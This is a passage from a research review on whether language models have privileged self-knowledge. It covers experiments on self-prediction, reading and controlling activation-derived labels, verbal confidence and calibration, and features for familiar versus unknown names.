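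They divide policy introspection by what the model has to work out. Short-term introspection predicts a property of the next few words, and long-term introspection predicts something that emerges only over a long response. Inverse introspection works backwards from a text τ to the input z that would most probably have produced it:

f(π, s) = argmax_z π(τ | z, s).

Introspect-Bench has 796 items in four tasks. In the short-term task, a model predicts a particular word of its own response, such as the second or third. In the long-term task, it predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning step by step. In one of the two inverse tasks, it tries to identify which of several paraphrased questions led to a given response of its own. In the other, it tries to guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself. Models scored between 38.2% and 60.4% on word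 prediction, but all scored above 90% on the clue game.

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is weaker evidence than the trained comparison, because the other models had not been trained on the target's behaviour and Naphade and colleagues did not control for similarity between models. Two copies of one model will tend to associate the same clues with the same words, which could help in the clue game without any self-knowledge.

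When GPT-5.2 predicted, without reasoning, what it would eventually choose in the dilemma task, its prediction was much closer to its choice after reasoning than its immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour before it reasons. But they measured closeness with KL divergence, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the model gives option A a probability of 70% after reasoning and 95% when it answers immediately, the divergence is about 0.32. If asking the model to predict itself only makes it less confident, lowering the 95% to 60%, the divergence falls to about 0.02, even though the model has no access to its future choice.

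Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, leaves this possibility open. When the researchers asked it to predict what it would choose after reasoning, attention in one late layer spread more widely over the dilemma. Copying this attention pattern into a run where the model answered immediately reproduced 23.9% of the shift in its preference. They suggest that spreading attention leads to broader, more careful analysis. If so, the request may have improved the model's thinking about the dilemma instead of giving it access to its future decision.

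### Later comparisons

Researchers have since applied the self-versus-outsider comparison to more practical questions, mostly with negative results. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case a model misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min), and the mistake nearly vanished when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's, using 23,944 examples about each model. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did.

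*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found no consistent advantage for self-prediction either. After training, Qwen could outperform Llama even at predicting Llama, though the model being predicted did have an advantage when Qwen3-8B was paired with GPT-OSS-20B. Much stronger models also made basic mistakes about themselves. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a simple arithmetic problem and predicted that adding a short misleading statement would not change their answer. When the statement was added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten.

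In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict the rates of their own behaviour, instead of single responses, across nine sets of behaviours. One set covered how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure in each of many school subjects. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their measured behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. The only reliable effect of the word "you" was that models reported less harmful behaviour.

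*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its own behaviour help a separate model predict what it will do in other cases. These explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, also had the advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) similarly found that Qwen3-8B was better than other models at explaining how changes to Qwen3-8B's activations would affect its output.

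### Running the prompt and reading off the result

Binder and colleagues suggest that a mechanism they call self-simulation would explain both the advantage they found and its limits. The question about the summits of Mount Fuji contains the original prompt. While reading the question, M1 could compute how it would continue that prompt, arriving at "Fuji" in its middle layers, and then pick out the second letter in later layers. M2 would compute its own continuation instead, perhaps "Everest", and would have to correct it using what it had learned about M1.

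The whole simulation fits into the computation of a single token. A model could not simulate a film review this way, because each word depends on the words before it, which would explain why M1 could not predict its own reviews. The middle layers could also hold "cat", "bear" and "bat" at different strengths, so the predictions would reflect how likely each response was. The changed-behaviour check also fits this explanation, because further training changes the weights that both the responses and the simulation depend on.

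Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 questions with randomly assigned labels, without ever asking it to predict anything. Afterwards, it could often predict which label it would use. The training had associated each question with a label, and the model could presumably retrieve that label both to use it and to predict it.

Binder and colleagues present self-simulation as speculation, but activation patching could test it. An experimenter could replace M1's middle-layer activations for "Fuji" with activations from a prompt that leads to "Everest". If M1 is simulating itself, its answer should change from "u" to "v".

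Self-simulation would give M1 privileged access without any monitoring. If a pocket calculator with a rounding fault were asked whether its answer to 2 ÷ 3 would end in a 6 or a 7, it could do the division and read off the last digit. It would predict that answer more accurately than a calculator without the fault could, yet it would have no information about its own circuits. Singh and colleagues say that self-simulation meets their condition of privileged access but not that of second-order computation. Lindsey similarly attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, not to explicit awareness of its own processing.

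Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's training on newer models and found further evidence that self-simulation is a narrow skill. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its reported and actual rates of behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that a model's response to one prompt is present in its activations when it reads that prompt, so training only has to connect it to the answer, whereas a tendency across hundreds of situations exists in the weights but may not be represented in the activations for any one of them. They suggest testing this by looking for such rates with a linear probe.

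### Telling a simulation from a report on a current state

In Binder's experiment, M1 had no earlier state to monitor, because it was predicting a response it had not yet given in that conversation. It could always work out the answer afresh. Monitoring could be detected in a case where rerunning the prompt gives the wrong answer.

Researchers could alter a model's activations while it reads "Near the summits of Mount", so that it is about to write "Everest" instead of "Fuji". They could stop it before it writes anything, switch off the intervention, quote the prompt again and ask what it had been about to write. The model would answer "Fuji" if it simulated its response from the new copy of the prompt, but could answer "Everest" if it used the activations stored from the first copy, even though nothing in the visible text points to that word. Answering "Everest" would show that the report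 depends on a past internal state, but not that the model represents that state as its own.

### How both results can hold

The trained and untrained results conflict less than they seem to. Binder and colleagues also found that most models did no better than the baseline before training, and Song and colleagues tested only models without such training. Ordinary training does little to teach a model to connect a question about its response with the response itself, but a few thousand examples may be enough to do so. Introspect-Bench is an exception because it found an advantage without training, though the advantage was modest and the study did not control for similarity.

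The type of question seems to matter at least as much. The clearest advantages appeared when the answer depended on the next word or two, and they mostly disappeared when the model had to predict the effect of an edit, its reaction to pressure or its average behaviour. A general theory of how chatbots behave helps with those questions, and an outsider can learn that theory too. Karvonen and colleagues raise another possibility, that models must learn this general theory first and can use private information only after much more training. They also suggest that the advantage may be fragile, since *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task. The positive result for self-explanations does not fully fit this account, because it came from models with no special training and concerned more than the next word.

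A more direct test would apply Binder's training to Song's pairs of models that differ only in their random starting points. Researchers could train both models in a pair to predict the first one's responses, then compare their accuracy on prompts where the two respond differently. If the first model still predicted its own responses better, broad differences between model families could not explain its advantage, but self-simulation could.

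## Reporting and controlling labels computed from activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked a model about its activations rather than asking it to predict its behaviour. They computed a label from the model's activations on each sentence, showed the model many labelled sentences, and asked it to label a new one. In other trials, they asked it to shift its activations towards a given label.

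The method comes from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. Someone looking at pictures of spiders, for example, might see a fear score computed from a brain scan and try to lower it by imagining something pleasant.

### From a sentence to a label

While a model processes a sentence, it has a residual stream vector for each token at each layer. Ji-An and colleagues chose a layer, averaged its vectors over the sentence to get **h̄**, and projected the average onto a direction **w**. They then compared the resulting number, a, with a threshold θ:

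a = **w** · **h̄**; the label is 1 if a is above θ, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold was the median value of a, so about half the sentences had each label.

Suppose the vectors held two numbers instead of thousands, and the three tokens of "Cheating is wrong" had activations of (2, 1), (4, −1) and (3, 3). Their average is (3, 1). If **w** is (0.6, 0.8), then a = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. If the median is 2.0, the label is 1 because 2.6 is above the median. A sentence with an average of (3, −1) would have a value of 1.0 and a label of 0.

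The sentences came from ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person accounts of acceptable and unacceptable acts. One direction came from a linear probe trained to tell the two kinds of act apart. The others were principal components. The first is the direction along which activations vary most across sentences, the second captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Ji-An and colleagues tested components up to the 512th, most of which had little to do with morality and no clear meaning.

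In the prompt, a user repeatedly asks the assistant to "say something", and each reply is a sentence from the dataset followed by its label. The instructions describe the label as a score of "the activation of your brain" but include no method for calculating it. An unlabelled sentence follows up to 256 of these examples, and the researchers check whether the model gives "0" or "1" the higher probability.

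### A small reportable space

Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it was given more examples. It learned the morality direction fastest and best, and it did better on early principal components than on later ones. It was still much less accurate than a linear classifier with direct access to its activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space.

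They estimated its size from the control trials. They divided how far a prompt moved the activations along its target component by how far it moved them along the components on average. The ratio was above 1 for components up to the 32nd and below 1 for the 128th and 512th, which suggests that the controllable space has between 32 and 128 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the model's residual stream. However, prompts aimed at an early component usually moved the activations less along that component than prompts aimed at other directions did, which is hard to reconcile with precise control.

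The reporting result has a simpler explanation, because the sentence to be labelled is in the prompt. If most of the examples labelled 1 describe kind acts, a model can label a new kind act 1 without monitoring its activations. Lindsey raises this possibility, and Ji-An and colleagues do not claim to have found any metacognitive ability beyond ordinary in-context learning, which is picking up a pattern from examples in a prompt.

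### Competing answers to one question

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) chose a target that seems harder to guess from the text. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B factual questions along with false claims, such as a statement, attributed to an encyclopedia, that the capital of France is New York. They measured how strongly each model represented "Paris" and "New York" while it reasoned towards an answer. They call these representations beliefs because they guide the answer, whether or not the model treats them as true.

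Their measure, belief dominance, uses the model to decode its own activations. The researchers take an activation from the reasoning, substitute it for "x" in the separate prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. The activation **h** scores ψ = 1 for the belief b if the continuation names it, and 0 if not. For a piece of reasoning g with |g| tokens in a model with L layers, belief dominance is the average score:

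BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(**h**ᵢₗ, b).

Four tokens and three layers give 12 activations. If six produce "Paris" and three produce "New York", the scores are 0.5 and 0.25. In practice, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used only a band of later layers and skipped positions where neither answer emerged.

They sorted these scores into low, medium and high, showed each model 30 labelled questions, and asked it to label others. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. Llama reached 46% for the true answer's dominance and 54% for the false answer's, while Gemma reached 48% and 42%. On questions where the two models' scores differed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. This is some evidence that a model has an advantage in predicting its own labels, but Llama and Gemma differ in many ways, and neither was compared with a nearly identical model.

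Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected an activation representing the false answer without changing the question. Gemma then rated the false answer's dominance as high 47% of the time, up from 17%, and the true answer's as high 23% of the time, down from 35%. Injecting an unrelated answer made little difference. Gemma's labels therefore depended on how it represented New York internally as well as on the text.

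It is less clear that Gemma was monitoring a belief. The correct labels came from an earlier run, in which the model reasoned about the question and answered it. In the labelling run it did neither, so there was no ongoing competition between Paris and New York for it to monitor. It could only estimate how the two answers would compete, and the injection may have changed only the inputs to that estimate. This is closer to the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed than to a report on a current state.

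Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also looked for signs that Llama uses information about conflict between its beliefs. When they told it to treat the user's claims as authoritative, it adopted the false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When they told it to trust its own knowledge, the rates were 11% and 7%. Llama followed both instructions more closely in high-conflict cases, where both answers were strongly represented. A conflict monitor could produce this pattern, but so could written reasoning in which Llama mentions both answers and then uses the instruction to choose between them.

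### Predicting the labels from the words alone

Singh and colleagues tested whether these labels can be predicted without the model's activations. Before a model's first layer, each token has a vector that depends only on the token itself, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. The researchers averaged these input vectors over each sentence and trained a linear probe on these averages to predict the principal-component labels, which came from deeper layers. With 100 to 400 training sentences, the probe predicted the labels at least as accurately as Llama did with the same number of examples in its prompt. Averaging the input vectors discards word order, so the labels must have depended largely on which words a sentence contained.

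For belief dominance, the probes received only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "New York". They did at least as well as the models:

| Accuracy in predicting belief dominance | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, after 30 examples | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on the subject and the false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
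| Probe on the true and the false answer | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The probes had an advantage, since they learned from 450 questions and the models from only 30. But the comparison shows that two names alone contain enough information to match the models' accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes pick up how common the names are, because models recall facts about common entities better and respond differently when a prompt contradicts those facts.

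As another control for the morality direction, they randomly shuffled the "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels before training the probe. The resulting probe still defined a direction, and each sentence had a definite position along it, but that position no longer followed from the sentence's meaning. A model that could read its activations along any direction should still have been able to learn the new labels. Instead, accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

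The models may have had too few examples, since a few hundred cannot determine an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions. Singh and colleagues therefore ran the shuffled-label test on a Qwen model, using a long prompt that contained enough examples. The model did well on the original labels but poorly on the shuffled ones.

These controls show that success on the original tasks does not demonstrate privileged access. They also weaken the case for a small metacognitive space, because the directions a model reports well may just be the ones easiest to infer from the wording. They do not show that the models ignored their activations, because a model that read its activations could score as well as one that relied on the wording when both methods predict the labels. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the task might establish privileged access. It would need labels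 that the model can learn but a text-only probe cannot.

The injection result from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues is harder to dismiss because the text stayed the same. Singh and colleagues answer that if a model estimates the label from the two names, changing its representation of one name will change the estimate, whether or not the model has information about that representation.

### Thinking about aquariums

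The control trials raise the same problem. In one version, Ji-An and colleagues asked the model to write a sentence that would have a given label. A model that has seen kind acts labelled 1 can write about a kind act, and its activations will change to match. In the other version, the researchers inserted a randomly chosen sentence as the model's reply. The effect was much smaller but still present, and it was generally larger in deeper layers and bigger models.

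Aoki and colleagues argue that even this second version does not require privileged access. The model can still infer from the examples what those labelled 1 have in common, so it may prepare a sentence about kindness, and traces of that plan may remain in its activations while it processes the inserted words.

Lindsey tested control without labels by naming the target concept in the prompt. He asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. He then measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence aligned with the concept vector for aquariums, using the vectors for other words as a baseline. In every model, the alignment was above the baseline and stronger than when the instruction was *not* to think about aquariums. In most models, the alignment was slightly above the baseline even with that negative instruction. Offering a reward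 for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction.

When Lindsey replaced the instruction with "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", the gap between the positive and negative versions shrank or disappeared, so merely mentioning the word does not explain this difference. In Claude Opus 4.1, the concept also faded by the last layer, where it could have influenced the next word, but it persisted in the Claude 3 models.

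*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the copying test to 25 open-weight models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. According to the summary by Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, almost every model could make a concept easier to detect in its activations, but when told not to think about the concept, models only made it as hard to detect as if nobody had mentioned it.

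So an instruction can change a model's activations without changing the words it writes. This does not require the model to monitor anything, and Lindsey says it may not involve introspective awareness. The model probably uses much the same mechanisms as when it writes about aquariums, and it does not need to know whether its activations changed as instructed.

### Raising a score of unknown meaning

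Aoki and colleagues asked a model to maximise a score while replying with the same sentence every time. After each reply, a probe read the activations on that sentence, and the model received only a score from 0 to 100. They did not tell the model whether the probe was measuring sentiment, moral acceptability or truth.

Each session had 50 turns. In some sessions, a more positive reading produced a higher score. In others, the researchers reversed the score, so that a reading of 70 appeared as 30. In a third group, the scores were random. If a model could control the measured quantity, it should have raised the reading in the first group and lowered it in the second.

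On sentences of neutral sentiment, the reading at the middle layer rose in all three groups. Without the reversed and random scores, this drift could easily have been mistaken for control. Aoki and colleagues compared the normal and reversed scores at the end of the sessions in 120 tests across four Llama and Qwen models, three datasets and five layers. Half of the tests used the probe's reading and half used the model's own judgement of the sentence, such as "positive" or "negative". The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 tests, including 19 of the 30 for Qwen3-8B but only six of the 30 for the larger Qwen3-32B. Even the significant effects were small, with the two groups' average readings less than half a standard deviation apart.

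Some of these effects might not involve control. A high score is good news in a game, and good news may itself make a model's activations more positive. Under normal scoring, a small positive shift would then raise the score and reinforce itself, while under reversed scoring it would lower the score and fade. The two groups would diverge even if the model wasn't controlling its activations. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the fact that 24 of the 45 significant results came from the sentiment dataset.

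Baldelli and colleagues reduced this risk by using 42 measures, most of them with no obvious meaning, and by asking models to lower each score as well as raise it. In their first experiment, a model wrote sentences and received scores computed from its own activations or another model's. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points in 20 turns, on a scale where 100 points cover nearly the whole range of ordinary sentences. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it had evidently learned from the scores which sentences worked, as an outside observer could.

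Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers held the sentence fixed. After 30 turns, the gap between the readings in "raise" and "lower" sessions was largest for Qwen3.5-27B, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The gap for the other seven models was no more than 0.2 points in either direction. Three models therefore seem to have some control that does not depend on choosing words, though far less than the free-writing results suggest.

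### Why a named target is easier

The word "aquariums" in a prompt gives the model a representation of the target. Attention can carry that representation forward to the sentence the model is copying, and training on ordinary text has already taught the model how to do this. A score alone doesn't provide that representation, so the model would have to vary its activations while repeating the same words, keep track of what changed, link the changes to the scores, and repeat whatever helped.

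Trial and error is also inefficient. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, with the target. A change of 10 units in a random direction would move the activations only about 0.16 units along the target, and half the time it would move them the wrong way. A model could do better by trying a few meaningful directions, such as happier or sadder, but it has only 50 rounded scores to learn from. People in neurofeedback experiments often practise for hours or days. Ji-An and colleagues point out that the connections in their brains can change during that time, whereas the models' weights stayed fixed.

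Failure at the hidden-target task is weak evidence against self-monitoring, because the model could have read its activations accurately without finding a way to change them. Aoki and colleagues likewise treat success as evidence of privileged control but do not treat failure as proof that a model lacks it.

Telling the model what the score measures may not help either. Baldelli and colleagues did this in half of their sessions. It made no difference to the two Qwen models, but Gemma's small effect at the end of the sessions appeared only with the explanation. Most of the explanations described something like a direction "among principal components 200 to 1000" of the network's activations, which, unlike "aquariums", gives a model nothing obvious to think about.

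## Whether stated confidence reads an internal signal

Confidence is a more natural target for self-monitoring than an obscure principal component, because training text contains many words for it and users often want to know how confident a model is. Suppose a user asks which Andrew Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993, a question from the trivia collection TriviaQA. A model answers "Sunset Boulevard" and states a confidence of 80%.

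The stated confidence of 80% could come from the question, which looks fairly hard because it asks about an exact date. It could come from the written answer, since *Sunset Boulevard* is a Lloyd Webber musical from about the right time. It could also come from an internal signal about this particular attempt, and only that signal is unavailable to an outside observer.

The text alone is quite informative about whether an answer is correct. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether models had answered questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Adding the chosen answer to the question raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for predictors trained on one model's record and by 7 for a predictor trained on the records of eight models. Adding the full response raised accuracy further, because its phrasing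 can indicate confidence. For example, "I believe the answer is 4" is less assured than "4".

### Calibration and sensitivity

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it says 80%. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group b by its number of answers, n:

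ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compares two imaginary models to show what this leaves out.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Stated confidence | Always 90% | 95% when right, 60% when wrong |
| ECE | 0 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. This calibration requires only the model's overall success rate, which it could have learned in training. Model B is worse calibrated but far more useful, because its metacognitive sensitivity (how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) is perfect.

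Sensitivity does not establish access either. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 geography questions right and 60 of 100 music questions, and always states 95% for geography and 60% for music. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is about 0.75, yet it has no information about any particular attempt.

Sensitivity also depends on how well someone does the task itself, so psychologists often adjust for performance. In a task where people decide whether they heard a faint tone, d′ is the distance between their evidence with and without the tone, in units of noise. Someone who reports 84% of the tones, and falsely reports one in 16% of the silent trials, has a d′ of about 2. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines meta-d′ as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to generate the person's confidence ratings. If an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would give ratings as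 informative as this person's, meta-d′ is 1 and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, so the ratings reflect only part of the evidence the person had.

Cacioli argues that this ratio has no clear meaning for open-ended questions, where a model doesn't choose between two alternatives. Cacioli instead proposes measuring how much of the uncertainty about correctness confidence removes, as a share of the total, I(correct; confidence) / H(correct). This share is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on TriviaQA when confidence was calculated from the probabilities of the words in their answers.

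An earlier version of this study found that less accurate models had more informative confidence. After Cacioli corrected the automatic grader, the finding weakened on one dataset and disappeared on the other. The original grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed when the answer was inside a longer sentence. Apparent differences in self-monitoring can therefore come from differences in how wordy the models are.

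### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options. These probabilities are part of how a model answers, so they are not yet a report about itself.

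For open-ended questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then measured P(True), the probability the model assigned to that answer being correct. They note that the models could not distinguish their own text from text someone else had supplied, so P(True) is a judgement about an answer, regardless of who wrote it.

They also trained models to estimate P(IK) ("I know"), the probability of answering correctly given only the question. The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA. Its estimates also changed with new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% once the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

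Kadavath and colleagues saw that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for models in general, so they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B answered correctly and 0.409 on those that only A did. Each model had some information about its own knowledge, but the differences were only about 6 percentage points.

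They then trained both models to predict each model's successes. B predicted B's successes better than A did (AUROC 0.872 versus 0.846), but the two predicted A's successes equally well (0.863).

Xiao and colleagues found even less self-knowledge in larger models. Llama3-70B was right 77.6% of the time when trained to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B was right 78.2% of the time when trained to predict the same thing about Llama. These figures are weak evidence, because Llama answered about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done as well. When the models could also see the responses, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether either model's responses were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which would let it check responses against the right answer.

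They also found that other models' records can help a model predict its own success. Qwen3-8B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.835 after training on its own record and 0.867 after training on the records of eight models, including itself. The second version was trained on about eight times as many examples, but seven-eighths of them concerned other models.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for private information in models' activations instead of their reports. They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B at the end of each question, before the model answered. The probes usually predicted a model's correctness about as well from another model's activations as from its own.

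The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that only one model answered correctly. A model's own activations now predicted its success better than the other model's activations did on factual questions, though still not on maths problems. The advantage grew in deeper layers, which fits the idea that it comes from each model's retrieval of particular facts.

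However, the advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA in a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The published figures imply that the probes on a model's own activations scored only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, close to guessing. The selection also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because the other model succeeds on these questions exactly where the target fails. Any sign of success in the other model's activations would therefore wrongly suggest that the target succeeds too. This probably exaggerates the advantage, but it could not create one if the activations reflected only the general difficulty of the questions.

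### Features for familiar names

A model can also decline to answer because it does not recognise a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of this behaviour with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, have a recognisable meaning.

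Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In all four categories, one feature was active mostly on known names and another mostly on unknown ones. The unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men", but not to the correct names.

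Adding the unknown-name feature to the activations made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions, and in one example it declined to answer a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name feature led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The unknown-name feature works partly by making some attention heads (the units that carry information between positions) attend less to the position of the name, from which they fetch facts.

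These features had much less effect on an explicit self-report. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, it leaned towards "Yes" even for names it did not know, and the features shifted its answer only slightly.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, question whether the model normally relies on these features even to decline. The original experiment added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself, which might trigger processes that ordinary prompts never do. Che and Li instead copied the value that a feature had on a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one, and measured

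ρ = (change in the rate of declining) / (natural difference in the rate of declining).

Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown names and 10% about known ones. If copying the feature's value raises the 10% to 15%, ρ, the fraction of the difference transferred, is 5/50, or 0.1. In the real experiment, both published features transferred only a small fraction. The unknown-name feature strongly affected behaviour only when the researchers set it beyond its natural range. A direction for refusing instructions had an effect at natural values, so the test can detect such effects.

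This doesn't show that models ignore familiarity. Che and Li also tried a simpler direction, the difference between average activations on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it in had a strong effect but removing it had little, as one would expect if other components carried the same information. In Gemma, the pattern was the reverse.

A model can also recognise a name without knowing the answer. In Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that signals by default that the model cannot answer, unless features for familiar names suppress that signal. In one case the model invented a paper by an author whose name it recognised, apparently because the familiar name had suppressed the signal even though the model could not recall the author's work. The researchers leave open whether the circuit reflects the model's awareness of what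 it knows or just a plausible guess from the name.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the difference between recognising a name and answering correctly about it in four Polish models. Simple statistics of the models' activations separated famous names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. On a strict test that required five correct answers out of five, the smallest model passed for none of 42 famous athletes and the largest passed for 19. Separating right answers from wrong ones about famous athletes was much harder. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model, but the results were inconsistent across models and grading rules.

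Familiarity is therefore closer to a property of the question than to a signal about the model's attempt to answer it. It depends on what each model learned in training, but an outsider can often estimate it from how famous the name is.

### How a confidence rating forms

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model produces its confidence rating, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a TriviaQA question, the model's earlier answer and then a request for a confidence category, with no written reasoning. The researchers wanted to know whether the model assesses its answer while processing it or only when asked for a rating.

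They compared the line break straight after the answer with the colon just before the rating. Attention cannot read later text, so the model's activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows. Adding a "high confidence" direction there raised the rating, and adding a "low confidence" direction lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 for the line break and at layers 30 to 35 for the colon. The same change one token after the line break had no effect.

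Next, they replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other questions, which lowered ratings to the lowest category. Restoring the original activation at the line break in a single layer partly restored the ratings. They also swapped this activation between questions. When a confidently rated answer was given the activation from a low-rated one, its rating fell, although its text was unchanged. Swaps between two confidently rated answers had no comparable effect.

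Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control position. Blocking attention from the colon directly to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the effect in earlier layers. So the model appears to assess the answer at the line break, store the result and retrieve it for the rating. The effects were partial, and they think other routes may contribute.

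The stored assessment records more than how probable the answer's words were. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Altering the position just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, had no effect on the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues call this second-order confidence because a separate computation evaluates the answer. Singh and colleagues define second-order computation more strictly, as requiring a representation of another representation.

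These experiments give good evidence of grounding, since changing the internal state changes the report. They don't show what the stored assessment is based on. The model could be storing a trace of a failed attempt to recall the answer at the line break, or just as easily a judgement that questions about musical premieres are usually hard. Moving either one to another question would change the rating there.

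The design also doesn't distinguish the model's own answer from anyone else's. The researchers inserted the earlier answer into the prompt, explaining that this gives the same activations as writing it. By the same reasoning, the model would give the same rating to an identical answer written by someone else. The model seems to use its own knowledge to judge how well an answer fits a question, and a more knowledgeable outsider may do that better. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 of the imaginary model that used only the topic.

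### Information that does not reach the report

Models often state less than researchers can recover from their activations. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes from four models. Two-thirds were about obscure or invented athletes, and the models' activations separated these names from famous ones almost perfectly, but the models declined only twice and hedged once.

The wording of a question can also change what a model claims to know. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly identified lignite as a brown, fibrous coal but said it did not know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another, it said it did not know when asked directly but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

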